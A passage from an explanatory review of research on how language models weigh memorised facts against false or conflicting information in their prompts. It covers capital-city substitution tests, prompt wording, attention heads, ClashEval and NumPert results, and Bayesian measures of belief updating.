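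Some of the differences behind these averages are even larger. On book authors, post-training reduced memorised answers by 59.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but increased them by 61.6 points in the Ministral-3 Instruct model of the same size. It's hard to draw any general lesson about post-training from this. The researchers also gave every model the prompt without the markers that normally separate a user's message from an assistant's reply. This kept the input identical, but the post-trained models were answering in a format they don't usually receive.

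The claim about frequency held up in 17 of the 31 models. Since the training text of the newer families isn't public, the researchers estimated how common each country's name is from web pages, Wikipedia and news, then sorted the countries into ten groups by frequency. They counted a model as supporting the claim if its rate of memorised answers had a rank correlation with frequency of at least 0.3 and was at least five points higher for the most common group than for the rarest. Pythia-12B is a clear example, with a rate of 10.9% for the rarest group and 74.5% for the most common.

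The effect was missing in the two largest Qwen3 models. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer 0.3% to 2.4% of the time in every group, and Qwen3-32B 9% to 16%, with no upward trend in either. The paper offers two explanations. Qwen3 trained on about 36 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for Pythia, so even rare countries may have appeared often enough for it to learn them firmly. Alternatively, the frequency estimate may not match Qwen3's training text.

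Frequency may make little difference in Qwen3-14B simply because its rate of memorised answers is almost zero. But the same model before post-training gave 21% to 32% memorised answers in every group, again with no rise for common countries, and a near-zero rate can't explain that. The lack of a rise fits the idea that extra training data evens out the differences.

### Small changes in wording

All the figures above for the 31 models come from one way of asking the question, and this turns out to matter more than anything else in the replication. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence and changed only the words after it, using 2,000 capital prompts per model and wording. These are the shares of memorised answers from Qwen3-14B:

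| Words after "The capital of Poland is London." | Memorised answers |
|---|---|
| Q: What is the capital of Poland? A: | 0.0% |
| The capital of Poland is | 71.0% |
| Of course, the capital of Poland is | 95.0% |

Qwen3-14B always followed the prompt with the wording in the first row and hardly ever did with the wording in the last. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2% between the same two wordings. The largest difference was 89.8 points in the Pythia family, for the 12-billion-parameter model, and 82.4 points in Ministral-3, for a Reasoning model. Only the GPT-2 models were fairly stable, with differences of 6.6 to 16.4 points.

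The effect of wording is listed as up to 80 points in the paper's abstract but 95 in its main text. The 95 is the difference between the first and last rows of the table when the prompt contains no other text. The 80 matches a separate test on the Pythia models alone, which compared wordings with and without a paragraph of unrelated text before the question. The larger number is the better guide to newer models.

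The effect may occur because each wording suggests a different kind of document. People write "of course" before things that everyone knows, so Warsaw is the more likely continuation. A question straight after a statement looks more like a reading exercise, where the answer is in the text.

The effect of asking a question also varies in direction. Dotsinski and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and it gave the memorised answer about 5% of the time. When they replaced the second sentence with a question, "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", that rose to about 50%, whereas in Qwen3-14B the question produced no memorised answers. Replacing "Redefine" with "Fact Check" lowered memorised answers slightly, to 3.4%, although the phrase ought to invite doubt.

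A result from one wording is therefore weak evidence about a model in general. Rewording the question could even reverse a comparison between two models. Testing several wordings and reporting the full range of results would at least show how much a conclusion depends on the wording.

### Unrelated text before the question

Fouilhé and colleagues also inserted a 128-token paragraph about plant cells, which mentions no countries or capitals, between the false sentence and the question. Pythia-2.8B preferred the stated city in 29% of cases without the paragraph and 93% with it. In other model families, the share of stated answers often fell, by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 points in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 base model. It rose by 22.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Reasoning model, so the direction of the effect can differ even within one family.

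The position of the paragraph also mattered. When the researchers moved it before the false sentence, so that the question came directly after that sentence, Pythia-2.8B's share of stated answers dropped from 92.5% to 40.7%. The false sentence had less influence when it was closer to the question, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

The content of the filler had a separate effect. Models generally gave the stated city less often when the filler consisted of true statements about other countries' capitals, and the drop was largest when these statements came both before and after the false sentence. With 512 tokens of this filler, Pythia-1.4B gave the stated city in 29.6% of cases when the false sentence came first and 7.8% when it was in the middle.

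In the replication, a coherent passage supporting the false answer raised the share of stated answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. But for some Pythia models, irrelevant prose of similar length had an effect of similar size. This complicates the finding that fluent counter-evidence changes models' answers more than a bare substitution does. Experiments that compare a short false sentence with a long persuasive passage should include an irrelevant passage as long as the persuasive one as a control.

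### Repeating a word without accepting the sentence

A model that replies "London" after being told that London is the capital of Poland may be repeating a city from the prompt rather than using the claim. Fouilhé and colleagues tested this in Pythia by changing the first sentence to "The capital of Poland is not London." The smallest model preferred London to Warsaw in 96% of cases after the original sentence and 97% after the denial. For the largest model, the rate fell from 51% to 9%, so the "not" clearly affected its answers.

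Even with the plant-cell paragraph in between, Pythia-1.4B chose the city that the prompt had ruled out 83% of the time. Stating the original false sentence twice raised every Pythia model's rate of stated answers to between 85% and 97%. At least for the smaller models, a high rate of stated answers is mostly a sign of copying, and testing a denied version of each sentence is an easy way to detect this.

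### Attention heads

Researchers have looked inside these models to see what produces each answer. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and each of its layers in turn adds to those numbers. *Attention heads* are the parts of a layer that move information from earlier tokens to later positions, for example from "London" to the position where the answer will appear. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 in total. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token it could write next.

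Because the layers add their outputs together, one can estimate how much each head contributes to the final scores. If **h** is a head's output and **u** is the list of weights that the model uses to score a given word, then the head's push towards London over Warsaw is

**h** · **u**(London) − **h** · **u**(Warsaw)

Yu and colleagues calculated a score for every attention head on 200 prompts, with a positive score if the head favoured the stated answer and a negative score if it favoured the memorised one. They found a head in the fifteenth layer that consistently favoured the memorised city. Multiplying part of that head's computation by −0.7 reversed its effect. On the full set of prompts, stated answers rose from 26% to 86% and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the head had a smaller effect, raising memorised answers only to 50%.

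The head's function seems to have more to do with geography than with truth, since the words it promotes most strongly are largely geographical. The same adjustment also failed on CounterFact, a set of facts from many fields, where it reduced both kinds of answer and increased the number of invalid answers.

Other heads affect the result by suppressing repetition. Ortu and colleagues found that the most influential heads all attend to the stated answer, even those that favour the memorised one. McDougall and colleagues, in *Copy Suppression* (2023), studied one of these heads in GPT-2 small and attributed at least 76.9% of its behaviour on ordinary text to lowering the score of a word the model was about to copy.

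Such a head might respond to falsehood or to repetition in general. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the false statements with true ones. Strengthening the heads should then have done no harm if they suppressed only falsehoods. But when the researchers multiplied the heads' attention to the stated word by ten, GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B each gave the right answer less than 70% of the time, although the prompt contained it. These heads evidently suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true.

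Some of the earlier success also came from hints in the prompts. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the memorised answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains "Microsoft". With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the memorised answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model without extended reasoning, Dotsinski and colleagues could raise the share of memorised answers only from 15% to 22% by adjusting the most influential heads they found.

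### Heads that change roles

Jin and colleagues, in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), described two groups of attention heads in the later layers: *memory heads*, which promote the memorised answer, and *context heads*, which promote the stated one. If heads had fixed roles like these, switching off one group would reliably make the model favour the other source.

Li, Chen and Tong switched off individual attention heads in Gemma-2B, using either a one-sentence contradiction or a coherent passage supporting the false capital. Two of the four heads with the largest effect on the single sentence had the opposite effect on the passage. Switching off one of them, in layer 9, raised the probability of the stated answer by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the passage. A head's role therefore depends on the rest of the prompt. Campregher and colleagues found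 that it also varies by subject. One head in Pythia-6.9B, for example, favoured the stated answer for locations and the memorised one for languages. Its effect averaged over all subjects was close to zero, so a search for heads with a large average effect would have missed it.

The heads also interfere with one another. With the passage in the prompt, Gemma-2B gave the memorised answer a probability of 0.03. This rose to 0.12 when Li, Chen and Tong switched off the most helpful head and to 0.24 when they switched off the top three, but only to 0.14 when they switched off the top ten. Changing an early head changes the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

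Their explanation is that a single head can learn both jobs. They worked it out for a simplified model with two layers and one head in each, which has to recall facts and also repeat whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a phrase. Let *C*₁ be the strength of the second head's attention to the stated answer and *C*₂ its attention to the subject, here Poland. Let *C*₃ and *C*₄ be how strongly the head then promotes the stated and the memorised answer. Attention grows exponentially with these strengths, so the model gives the memorised answer when

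exp(*C*₁) · *C*₃ < exp(*C*₂) · *C*₄

and the stated answer otherwise. No part of this model checks which source is more reliable. The outcome depends on strengths left over from training on two separate tasks, which would help to explain why irrelevant changes to a prompt can reverse the answer. Real models have many more heads and less tidy training, so the inequality illustrates how a conflict can arise without predicting when a particular model will give way.

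They also designed a method that accounts for these interactions. The model runs once on the prompt, and the software saves the outputs of a few selected heads. The model then runs again with scaled copies of those outputs added in. On capitals, this raised Gemma-2B's rate of memorised answers from 15.1% to 95.1% with the single sentence and from 1.1% to 93.0% with the passage. Nearly all the memorised capitals were therefore still recoverable despite the false context.

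### Reading and replacing internal states

The *logit lens* shows how an answer develops from layer to layer. It applies the scoring step that normally follows the last layer to the unfinished state after each earlier layer. Fouilhé and colleagues used it on 500 prompts per condition and found that the scores of the stated and memorised capitals separated clearly only in the second half of each network.

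*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the lens's limits for non-specialists. The lens shows what can be read from a state, but the model may not use that information, and it may use other information that the lens doesn't reveal. The separation could therefore begin earlier than the lens suggests. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues saw almost nothing in the first 15 layers and about half of the final scores appearing in the last layer. They suspected that the lens might be unreliable for larger models.

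*Activation patching* replaces one of a model's internal states to test whether the model uses it. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which the model normally completes with Paris and Rome. The experimenter saves the internal states from the first prompt, then runs the second with one of them copied into the same place. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that state was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the answer stays the same, the relevant information was somewhere else. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

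In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 to follow an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. The models did so with 85% to 95% accuracy. The team then compared two prompts that both contained the sentence "The capital of France is London" and asked for the capital, but gave opposite instructions. They patched states from one run into the other to find the layers where a replacement changed the answer from Paris to London or back.

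In each model, they traced the difference to a single direction (a particular combination of the numbers in the model's state) in one layer. Moving the state along that direction switched the model between the two sources. The same direction worked in versions of the models without the special training, and on prompts with no instruction about the context.

This is compatible with heads that change roles, because many different heads could feed into one shared signal. It also suggests why wording has such large effects. A phrase like "of course" may shift that signal much as an explicit instruction does, although none of these studies measured this. The experiments covered models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and outside researchers can't repeat them on closed models such as GPT-5.4 because patching requires access to a model's internal states.

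## Changing a number by measured amounts

A false capital is simply false, but a false number can be slightly wrong or absurdly wrong. An experimenter can therefore plot how often a model adopts a stated number against how wrong the number is, as a pharmacologist plots response against dose. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, built such a scale from 1,294 questions in six domains. GPT-4o wrote the questions from medical reference pages, news reports and Wikipedia articles, and each question comes with a document that contains the answer. The way the researchers altered that answer depends on the domain:

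- They multiplied drug doses, sports records and figures in the news by ten factors: 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 and 10.
- They moved years in steps of 20, up to a century earlier or later.
- They altered the names of people and places slightly, significantly or comically. "Bob Green" became "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

Each model answered closed-book first, then with the original document and with each altered version.

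### The olanzapine question

One question is about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for adults with agitation. The reference answer is 30 mg, and GPT-4o's closed-book answer was 20 mg.

| Dose in the document | Multiple of the reference | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 0.1 | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 0.4 | 20 mg |
| 30 mg | 1 | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 1.5 | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 10 | 20 mg |

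A test with a single replacement value would have been misleading here, because GPT-4o would appear to follow documents if tested only with 45 mg and to ignore them if tested only with 300 mg.

The model's first answer, 20 mg, was also wrong. The document stating 30 mg led it to the correct answer, and the one stating 45 mg led it to a different wrong answer. When the model went back to 20 mg, it avoided repeating a tenfold overdose but still didn't give the reference answer.

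Distance from the model's own answer doesn't fully explain the pattern. GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg, yet it accepted 45 mg, a factor of 2.25 away, and rejected 12 mg, a factor of 1.67 away. Distance from the reference dose of 30 mg fits better, since 45 mg is a factor of 1.5 away and 12 mg a factor of 2.5. Perhaps the model had stored some information about the right dose that its closed-book answer didn't reveal, or perhaps a low figure seems implausible as a maximum.

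A model that rejects a document's claim can also give a different answer from the one it gives from memory. Asked where Ivan Rybovalov was born, GPT-4o answered Kharkiv closed-book. When the document gave his birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis", it answered Simferopol, which is correct. The model may have worked this out from the garbled name or from a clue elsewhere in the document.

### Three measures and two denominators

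Wu and colleagues define three measures:

- *Accuracy* is the probability of a right answer, given that the document or the memorised answer is right.
- *Prior bias* is the probability of a wrong answer when the document is right and the memorised answer is wrong.
- *Context bias* is the probability of a wrong answer when the document is wrong and the memorised answer is right.

Most versions of the olanzapine question don't count towards any of these, because the model's memorised answer of 20 mg is wrong, and the document is also wrong unless it gives 30 mg.

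The paper gives two different rates of context bias. For Claude Opus, the rate in the text is 15.7%, but the main results table shows the model adopting the wrong document in 31.3% of cases where its memorised answer was right. The table's figures are twice those in the text for every model, and for prior bias as well. Claude Opus answered correctly in 58.5% of cases where only its memory was right and in 90.1% where only the document was right, and its reported accuracy of 74.3% is the plain average of the two. The 15.7% is therefore a share of all conflicts, with the two kinds weighted equally, while the 31.3% is a share of only those conflicts in which the model's memory was right.

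The 31.3% figure is more useful because it measures how often a false document displaces a right answer. The written definition would give 41.5%, because it counts every wrong answer, including the 10.2% that matched neither source. The table below uses the larger denominators. None of these 2024 models had an extended-reasoning mode.

| Model | Memory right: kept it | Memory right: adopted the document | Document right: adopted it | Document right: kept memory | Accuracy |
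|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% | 5.1% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% | 4.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% | 5.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% | 4.1% | 50.0% |

These models seldom kept a wrong memorised answer when the document was right, as Kortukov and colleagues also found with real documents. Far more often, they replaced a right memorised answer with a wrong one from the document. A program that always copied the document would score 50% in the accuracy column, as would one that always answered from memory, and Llama-3 did no better than either.

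### Why some of the documents must be right

If every document in a test is wrong, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring them all. Including enough documents that correct the model's mistakes removes this shortcut.

An October 2026 rerun by Pham Van and Tran had too few unaltered documents. It used 10,942 ClashEval records without balancing them, so 89% of the documents contained an altered answer. The score was again correct answers minus wrong ones, here in percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8B, their own method for weighing the two sources scored −29.1. GenRead, in which the model writes its own background passage and ignores the document, scored −9.5. It abstained on 62% of the questions, which helps the score when most documents are wrong. On the unaltered documents, however, GenRead scored 53.9 points lower than their method.

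With the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a method that treats every document as wrong did as well as theirs on the full set, but worse when a quarter of the documents were unaltered. As they argued, the best method depends on what share of the documents is correct, which the experimenter chooses in a test. The rerun covers only these two open models, so it doesn't update ClashEval's figures for closed models.

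### Distance and confidence

Wu and colleagues found that models adopted a stated value less often the further it was from the expected one. They fitted a straight line to each model's results, and the lines for more accurate models started lower and fell more steeply. When values were altered to the same degree, Claude Opus adopted the false values about 30% less than GPT-4o did.

The paper describes the distance in two ways, as distance from the model's own answer and as distance from the reference. These are the same when the memorised answer is right but can differ when it is wrong, as in the olanzapine question.

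The size of a change is also mixed up with the plausibility of the new value. In one example, moving the year 1976 forward by 77 years gives 2053, which a model can reject for a past event without knowing the right year. For places, a slight change substitutes a similar real city, while stronger ones invent a name. A larger change can also make a value more plausible. One example lists 49.45 seconds as the Olympic speed-skating record for 10,000 metres, which would require more than 700 kilometres per hour. GPT-4o accepted 8 minutes and 10 seconds, which is ten times the reference but certainly more plausible. The falling lines are good evidence that models react to the size of an error, but they don't show how much of the reaction depends on a memorised answer. Repeating the test on questions that a model can't answer closed-book would help to separate the effect of memory from that of plausibility.

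Wu and colleagues separately tested the effect of confidence, which they measured as the probability a model gave to the words of its own closed-book answer. They could do this for only three models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3. The higher the probability, the less often the model adopted the document's answer. The slope of adoption rate against probability ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so raising the probability from 20% to 80% lowers adoption by 6 to 27 percentage points, depending on the slope.

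The researchers couldn't set a model's confidence, so the questions it answers confidently may also differ in other ways, such as how common their subject is. A closed-book answer is also an imperfect measure of the prior. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models for numbers such as the lengths of two rivers, and separately asked which river was longer. The models' comparisons often contradicted their own numbers, and would have been right more often had they followed them. The order in which the question named the rivers had a large effect, and the rivers' fame had a smaller one. A model that answers "20 mg" to a direct question may therefore draw on something else when the same question comes with a document, especially if the model is small. Letting the models reason in writing brought their comparisons closer to their numbers.

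### Using confidence to choose a source

If a model's confidence indicates which source is right, software can use it to choose between answers. Wu and colleagues kept whichever answer had the higher average word probability, the closed-book one or the one given after reading the document. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. The improvement was limited because answers copied from a document nearly always get a high probability. Comparing percentiles instead, with each answer ranked against others of its own kind, raised accuracy to 75.4%. Choosing the closed-book answer at random, often enough to produce the same prior bias, gave 57.5%.

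With the percentile method, prior bias rose from 2.1% to 8.5% of all conflicts, or from about 4% to 17% of those in which the document was right. Ranking each kind of answer separately also tends to make the method choose both sources about equally often. That suits a test where each source is right half the time, but in a system whose documents are mostly reliable, the method would probably discard many right answers.

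The size of a disagreement between a document and a model's memory can't show which is right either. If the document says 300 mg and the model remembers 20 mg, the two differ by a factor of 15 whichever is wrong. Pham Van and Tran measured how much Llama-3.1-8B's next-word probabilities changed when it read a false context, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average was 0.375 for questions the model could answer closed-book and 0.367 for those it couldn't, a difference well within the margin of error.

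### Instructions, extra documents and half-changed texts

The standard ClashEval prompt is "Use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question." Wu and colleagues also tried a strict prompt that forbade prior knowledge and a loose one that invited the model to use its judgement. With the loose prompt, adoption was lower and fell more steeply as confidence rose, so some of the adoption in the main results reflects how the models interpreted the prompt.

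Adding four related documents to the prompt made models more resistant to false values but less likely to use correct documents. GPT-4o's adoption of false values fell from 58.2% to 38.3% on questions it could answer from memory, while its use of correct documents fell only from 90.3% to 86.8%. The tradeoff was worse for Claude Opus, whose adoption of false values fell from 28.7% to 23.7% while its use of correct documents fell from 90.1% to 77.8%.

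Experimenters can also vary how much of a text they change. *MemoReason* (September 2026) replaced an increasing share of the names in documents with fictitious ones and asked questions that required reasoning over the text. The models included Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced names rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. The study's explanation is that a half-changed document contains false statements about names the models still recognise, whereas a fully changed one has no familiar names left to conflict with memory. A test that compares only the original and fully changed versions would therefore miss the drop in the middle.

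### Edits that should and should not change a verdict

In fact-checking, a small change to a number can make a true claim false or leave it true. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, tested both cases with real claims about numbers. A model reads a claim and the evidence and decides whether the claim is true. The researchers applied the value swap to the claim instead of the evidence.

If a true claim contains "25 percent", changing the figure to "between 30 and 40 percent" makes the claim false, while changing it to "between 20 and 30 percent" keeps it true. The true version is a control for models that answer "false" whenever a claim and its evidence have different wording. Such a model would catch every false range, but it would also reject every valid one. The valid ranges also test whether a model has trouble with ranges in general.

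The results below come from prompts without worked examples. Each kind of range edit covers 188 true claims. The last column applies the limits given earlier for pair accuracy, treating the two ranges made from one claim as a pair.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Accepted the unaltered claim | Accepted a valid range | Rejected a false range | Possible pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | On | 76% | 78% | 91% | 69–78% |
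| GPT-5 | On | 76% | 73% | 92% | 65–73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 85% | 80% | 75% | 55–75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 72% | 62% | 90% | 52–62% |
| GPT-4o | None | 80% | 55% | 91% | 47–55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 83% | 44% | 93% | 37–44% |

Of these models, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning was the best at rejecting false ranges, but it scored worst on pairs because it also rejected more than half of the valid ranges. GPT-4o-mini scored lowest on the edits that should flip the verdict, but it beat GPT-4o on pairs.

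The same problem affects how the paper reports robustness. It subtracts a model's accuracy on unaltered true claims from its accuracy on the falsified ones, which gives GPT-5 a "gain" of 16 points on false ranges. Accuracy on the true claims counts "true" answers and accuracy on the falsified ones counts "false" answers, so any model that leans towards "false" will appear to improve. Aarnes and Setty also flipped claims only from true to false, because a false claim may be wrong in several ways and correcting one number need not make it true. They did edit the numbers in claims that were already false, and most of the models still rejected over 90% of these, but a model that always answers "false" would reject all of them.

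The edits that should flip the verdict also change the number by roughly increasing amounts. One raises it by 10% and writes it in words, another changes it by 40% or 50%, rounds it and adds "about", and a third substitutes a random number of the same length. GPT-4o-mini rejected 57%, 68% and 79% of these claims, and GPT-4o rejected 73%, 89% and 91%. GPT-5's rejection rate did not rise steadily, at 86%, 94% and 89%. The changes in format complicate the comparison, but the trend for the two GPT-4o models fits ClashEval, where models were also most likely to accept small errors. In one case, a model's written reasoning treated the gap between $330,000 in the claim and $300,000 in the evidence as minor. Whether a 10% error makes a claim false is partly a matter of judgement.

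The largest drops came from edits whose correct verdict is even less clear. When Aarnes and Setty replaced the digits with "#" signs, they expected the verdict "false", which GPT-5 gave only 20% of the time. The models often treated the signs as a placeholder and filled in the number from the evidence. But a claim with its number hidden doesn't contradict the evidence, and the models couldn't answer that it was impossible to check. Changing "4%" to "-4%" lowered GPT-5's accuracy to 33%, though on only 51 claims. Models often took the minus sign for a typing error. These results show how models read damaged text, but they are weak evidence that models can't compare numbers.

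Adding examples of altered claims to the prompt improved results on the edits that should flip the verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning rose from 59% to 88% on negative numbers. But it also accepted only 63% of unaltered true claims, down from 72%, and 55% of valid ranges, down from 62%, so part of the improvement came from answering "false" more often.

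## How large an update the evidence warrants

The ClashEval models adopted a document's number less often when they were confident in their own answer. That is sensible, but an adoption rate can't show whether a model was cautious enough. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the amount the probability should have moved.

### Evidence as addition

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. The *odds* of A are its probability divided by that of B, so a model that is 95% sure of A gives it odds of 19. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence would be if A were true than if B were. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes an addition:

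log-odds after = log-odds before + log of the likelihood ratio

Suppose a witness who is right 70% of the time says the answer is B rather than A. Whatever the model's prior, its odds on A should be multiplied by 0.3/0.7. A prior of 95% on A should therefore fall to 89%, which leaves the model's answer unchanged, while a prior of 55% should fall to 34%, which changes the answer to B.

A flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes, would make the first model look unresponsive to evidence and the second responsive, although both updated by exactly the right amount. It would also miss a severe overreaction that leaves the answer unchanged, such as a drop in confidence from 95% to 51%. For a yes-or-no question, Bayes' rule gives a threshold like the one Pham Van and Tran derived for documents: a model that holds its answer with probability *p* should switch only if the source that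 disagrees is right with probability *r* greater than *p*.

### A prior that counts for too little

Kawada and Kellis (September 2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, propose a formula for what models do instead. Let *q*(*y*) be the probability a model gives to answer *y* before it sees any outside help. A tool or a user then proposes one particular answer. The model's final probability for each answer is

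*p*(*y*) ∝ *q*(*y*)^*w* × *B*(*y*)

where *B* is a boost for the proposed answer and equals 1 for all the others, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. The exponent *w* is the weight on the prior. A Bayesian has a weight of one, so the evidence changes the odds of the proposed answer and leaves the rest of the prior alone. A weight below one flattens the prior, so that the model becomes less sure of what it believed merely because a message arrived.

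The paper's example is the sum 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. The numbers that follow are invented. A model gives 127 a probability of 0.80, 137 a probability of 0.15 and 138 a probability of 0.05. A tool's report multiplies the odds of the reported value by ten. This factor would be correct if the tool were right five times in six and its errors were split evenly between the other two answers, because (5/6) ÷ (1/12) = 10. The table gives the odds of the reported value against 127, and the model accepts the value if these odds exceed one.

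| Tool reports | Odds before | Bayesian, *w* = 1 | Model with *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| 138 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 3.3 |

The Bayesian accepts 137 but rejects 138, because a factor of ten can't overcome prior odds of 16 to 1 against it. The model with a weight of 0.4 accepts both. It first raises the prior odds to the power 0.4, which turns 0.19 into 0.51 and 0.06 into 0.33, and then applies the same factor of ten.

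To measure the weight, Kawada and Kellis recorded the log-probabilities that a model gave to several wrong values for the same sum before it had seen any of them. They then showed it each value in a separate trial and recorded the log-probabilities again. The weight, *w*, is the slope of the line when each value's log-odds relative to the right answer after the message are plotted against those before it. In nine open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters, *w* ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. They took these measurements at the point where the model begins its answer, with no written reasoning before it.

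The weight also depended on the source, and in all nine models it was lower when a tool proposed the value (0.00 to 0.44) than when a user did (0.30 to 0.85). The boost was usually far larger than in the example, with a typical size ranging from a factor of about a thousand in one model to more than a quadrillion in another.

A prior with a low weight can still have an effect. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most frequent wrong answer in 65% of trials, but it adopted comparable wrong values that it had never produced in only 6%. A faulty tool therefore does the most harm when it makes the same mistakes as the model, and a test that inserts random errors will underestimate that harm.

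The formula is also approximate, because part of the boost goes to values near the proposed one. This may be why a wrong value can help. On sums that the models almost never solved alone, showing them a wrong value close to the correct one raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. But on sums they solved 76% of the time alone, it lowered that share to 22%.

A weight below one is not necessarily irrational, for two reasons. First, a Bayesian should give a smaller boost to a value that the source often reports by mistake. If users tend to make the same mistakes as the model, values to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability deserve smaller boosts, and the weight falls below one even for a perfect reasoner. This doesn't fit the tool results well, though, because calculators shouldn't make those mistakes and the weights for tools were even lower. Second, Bayes'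 rule takes the prior as given, even when it is bad. On most of the sums selected for this comparison, the model initially gave a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. Discounting such a prior could make its answers more accurate.

### Rejecting an answer and using it anyway

A model could avoid following bad proposals by checking them first. Kawada and Kellis tested this by giving models the same items in three separate tasks: solving the problem alone, judging a proposed answer, and solving the problem after a user or tool proposed that answer.

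The clearest results come from logic puzzles that require setting each of several variables to true or false so that every condition on a short list holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check against the list. The researchers gave twelve open models proposals that broke at least one condition. When asked to judge these proposals with room for written working, eleven models rejected 90% to 100% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. When the researchers offered the same proposals as help with the puzzle, the models adopted 93% to 100% of those they had rejected, and Qwen3-32B adopted all of them after rejecting every proposal as a judge.

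The paper's abstract describes models as adopting answers "even after internally verifying their invalidity", a stronger claim than the design supports. Judging and solving took place in separate trials, so no model had its own rejection in context when it adopted the answer. The result shows that, when solving a problem, models don't apply a check they can perform on request.

The high rejection rates are weak evidence of ability because the judging task with written working included only invalid proposals, so a model that called everything invalid would have scored 100%. When models had to give a one-word verdict on a mixture of valid and invalid proposals, ten of the twelve did no better than chance. A test that asked about individual conditions gives better evidence of ability. Eleven models scored 67% to 100% on it, where chance is 50%.

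Adopting a bad proposal may also be the easiest way to give any answer. Ministral-3B, for example, could solve only 2.6% of the puzzles alone. The gap was less uniform in physics and molecular biology. Where the judging results were informative, adoption after a rejection ranged from 42% to 99% across combinations of model and task. A rejection measurably reduced adoption only when the task was to write out the complementary strand of a piece of DNA, which is the easiest task to check.

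Most models wrote almost nothing before using a proposal, even when they had space for thousands of tokens. Gemma-4-31B, an exception, adopted 93% of wrong proposals when it had to answer at once. When it could reason first, it adopted 45% in the third of trials where it reasoned least and 21% in the third where it reasoned most. Longer reasoning may close part of the gap, but this comparison doesn't prove it, because the experiment didn't control how long the model reasoned in those trials.

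The study also found a possible internal cause. The last digit of 4 × 28 + 15 must be 7, so checking that digit is enough to reject 138 but not 137. A simple classifier could tell from Llama-3.1-8B's internal state whether a proposed value passed this check, with 84% accuracy. Yet pushing the state in the corresponding direction hardly affected the answer, so Llama evidently held the information without using it. A similar push in Gemma-4-E4B raised acceptance from 37% to 53%.

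The evidence comes from a single preprint that no other group has replicated. Its more than ten million trials make the percentages precise, but a flaw in the prompts or the formula could still bias them. The puzzles are artificial, the models are all open, and the method needs answer probabilities, which are unavailable for many closed models.

### Why tests find both too much updating and too little

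Kawada and Kellis found that models give up their priors too readily, while other studies find that models move too little. Both can be true of the same model, because an update can go wrong in two places:

log-odds after = *w* × log-odds before + *k* × log of the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule requires both *w* and *k* to be one. A model with a low *w* gives too little weight to its prior, and one with a low *k* gives too little weight to the evidence. If both are 0.4, the two errors cancel at the switching point, so the model switches answers in exactly the same cases as a Bayesian. Its flip rate would therefore earn a perfect score, even though its probabilities are always too close to even.

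Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured something close to *k*. They compared the probabilities a model gave to pairs of classes, such as two rival categories for the same thing, before and after it read a piece of evidence. To find the likelihood ratio, they told the model that each class in turn was true and recorded the probability it then assigned to the evidence text. Under Bayes' rule, the log of this ratio should equal the change in log-odds between the two classes. Because the ratio comes from the model's own probabilities, the test measures whether they are consistent, not whether they are correct.

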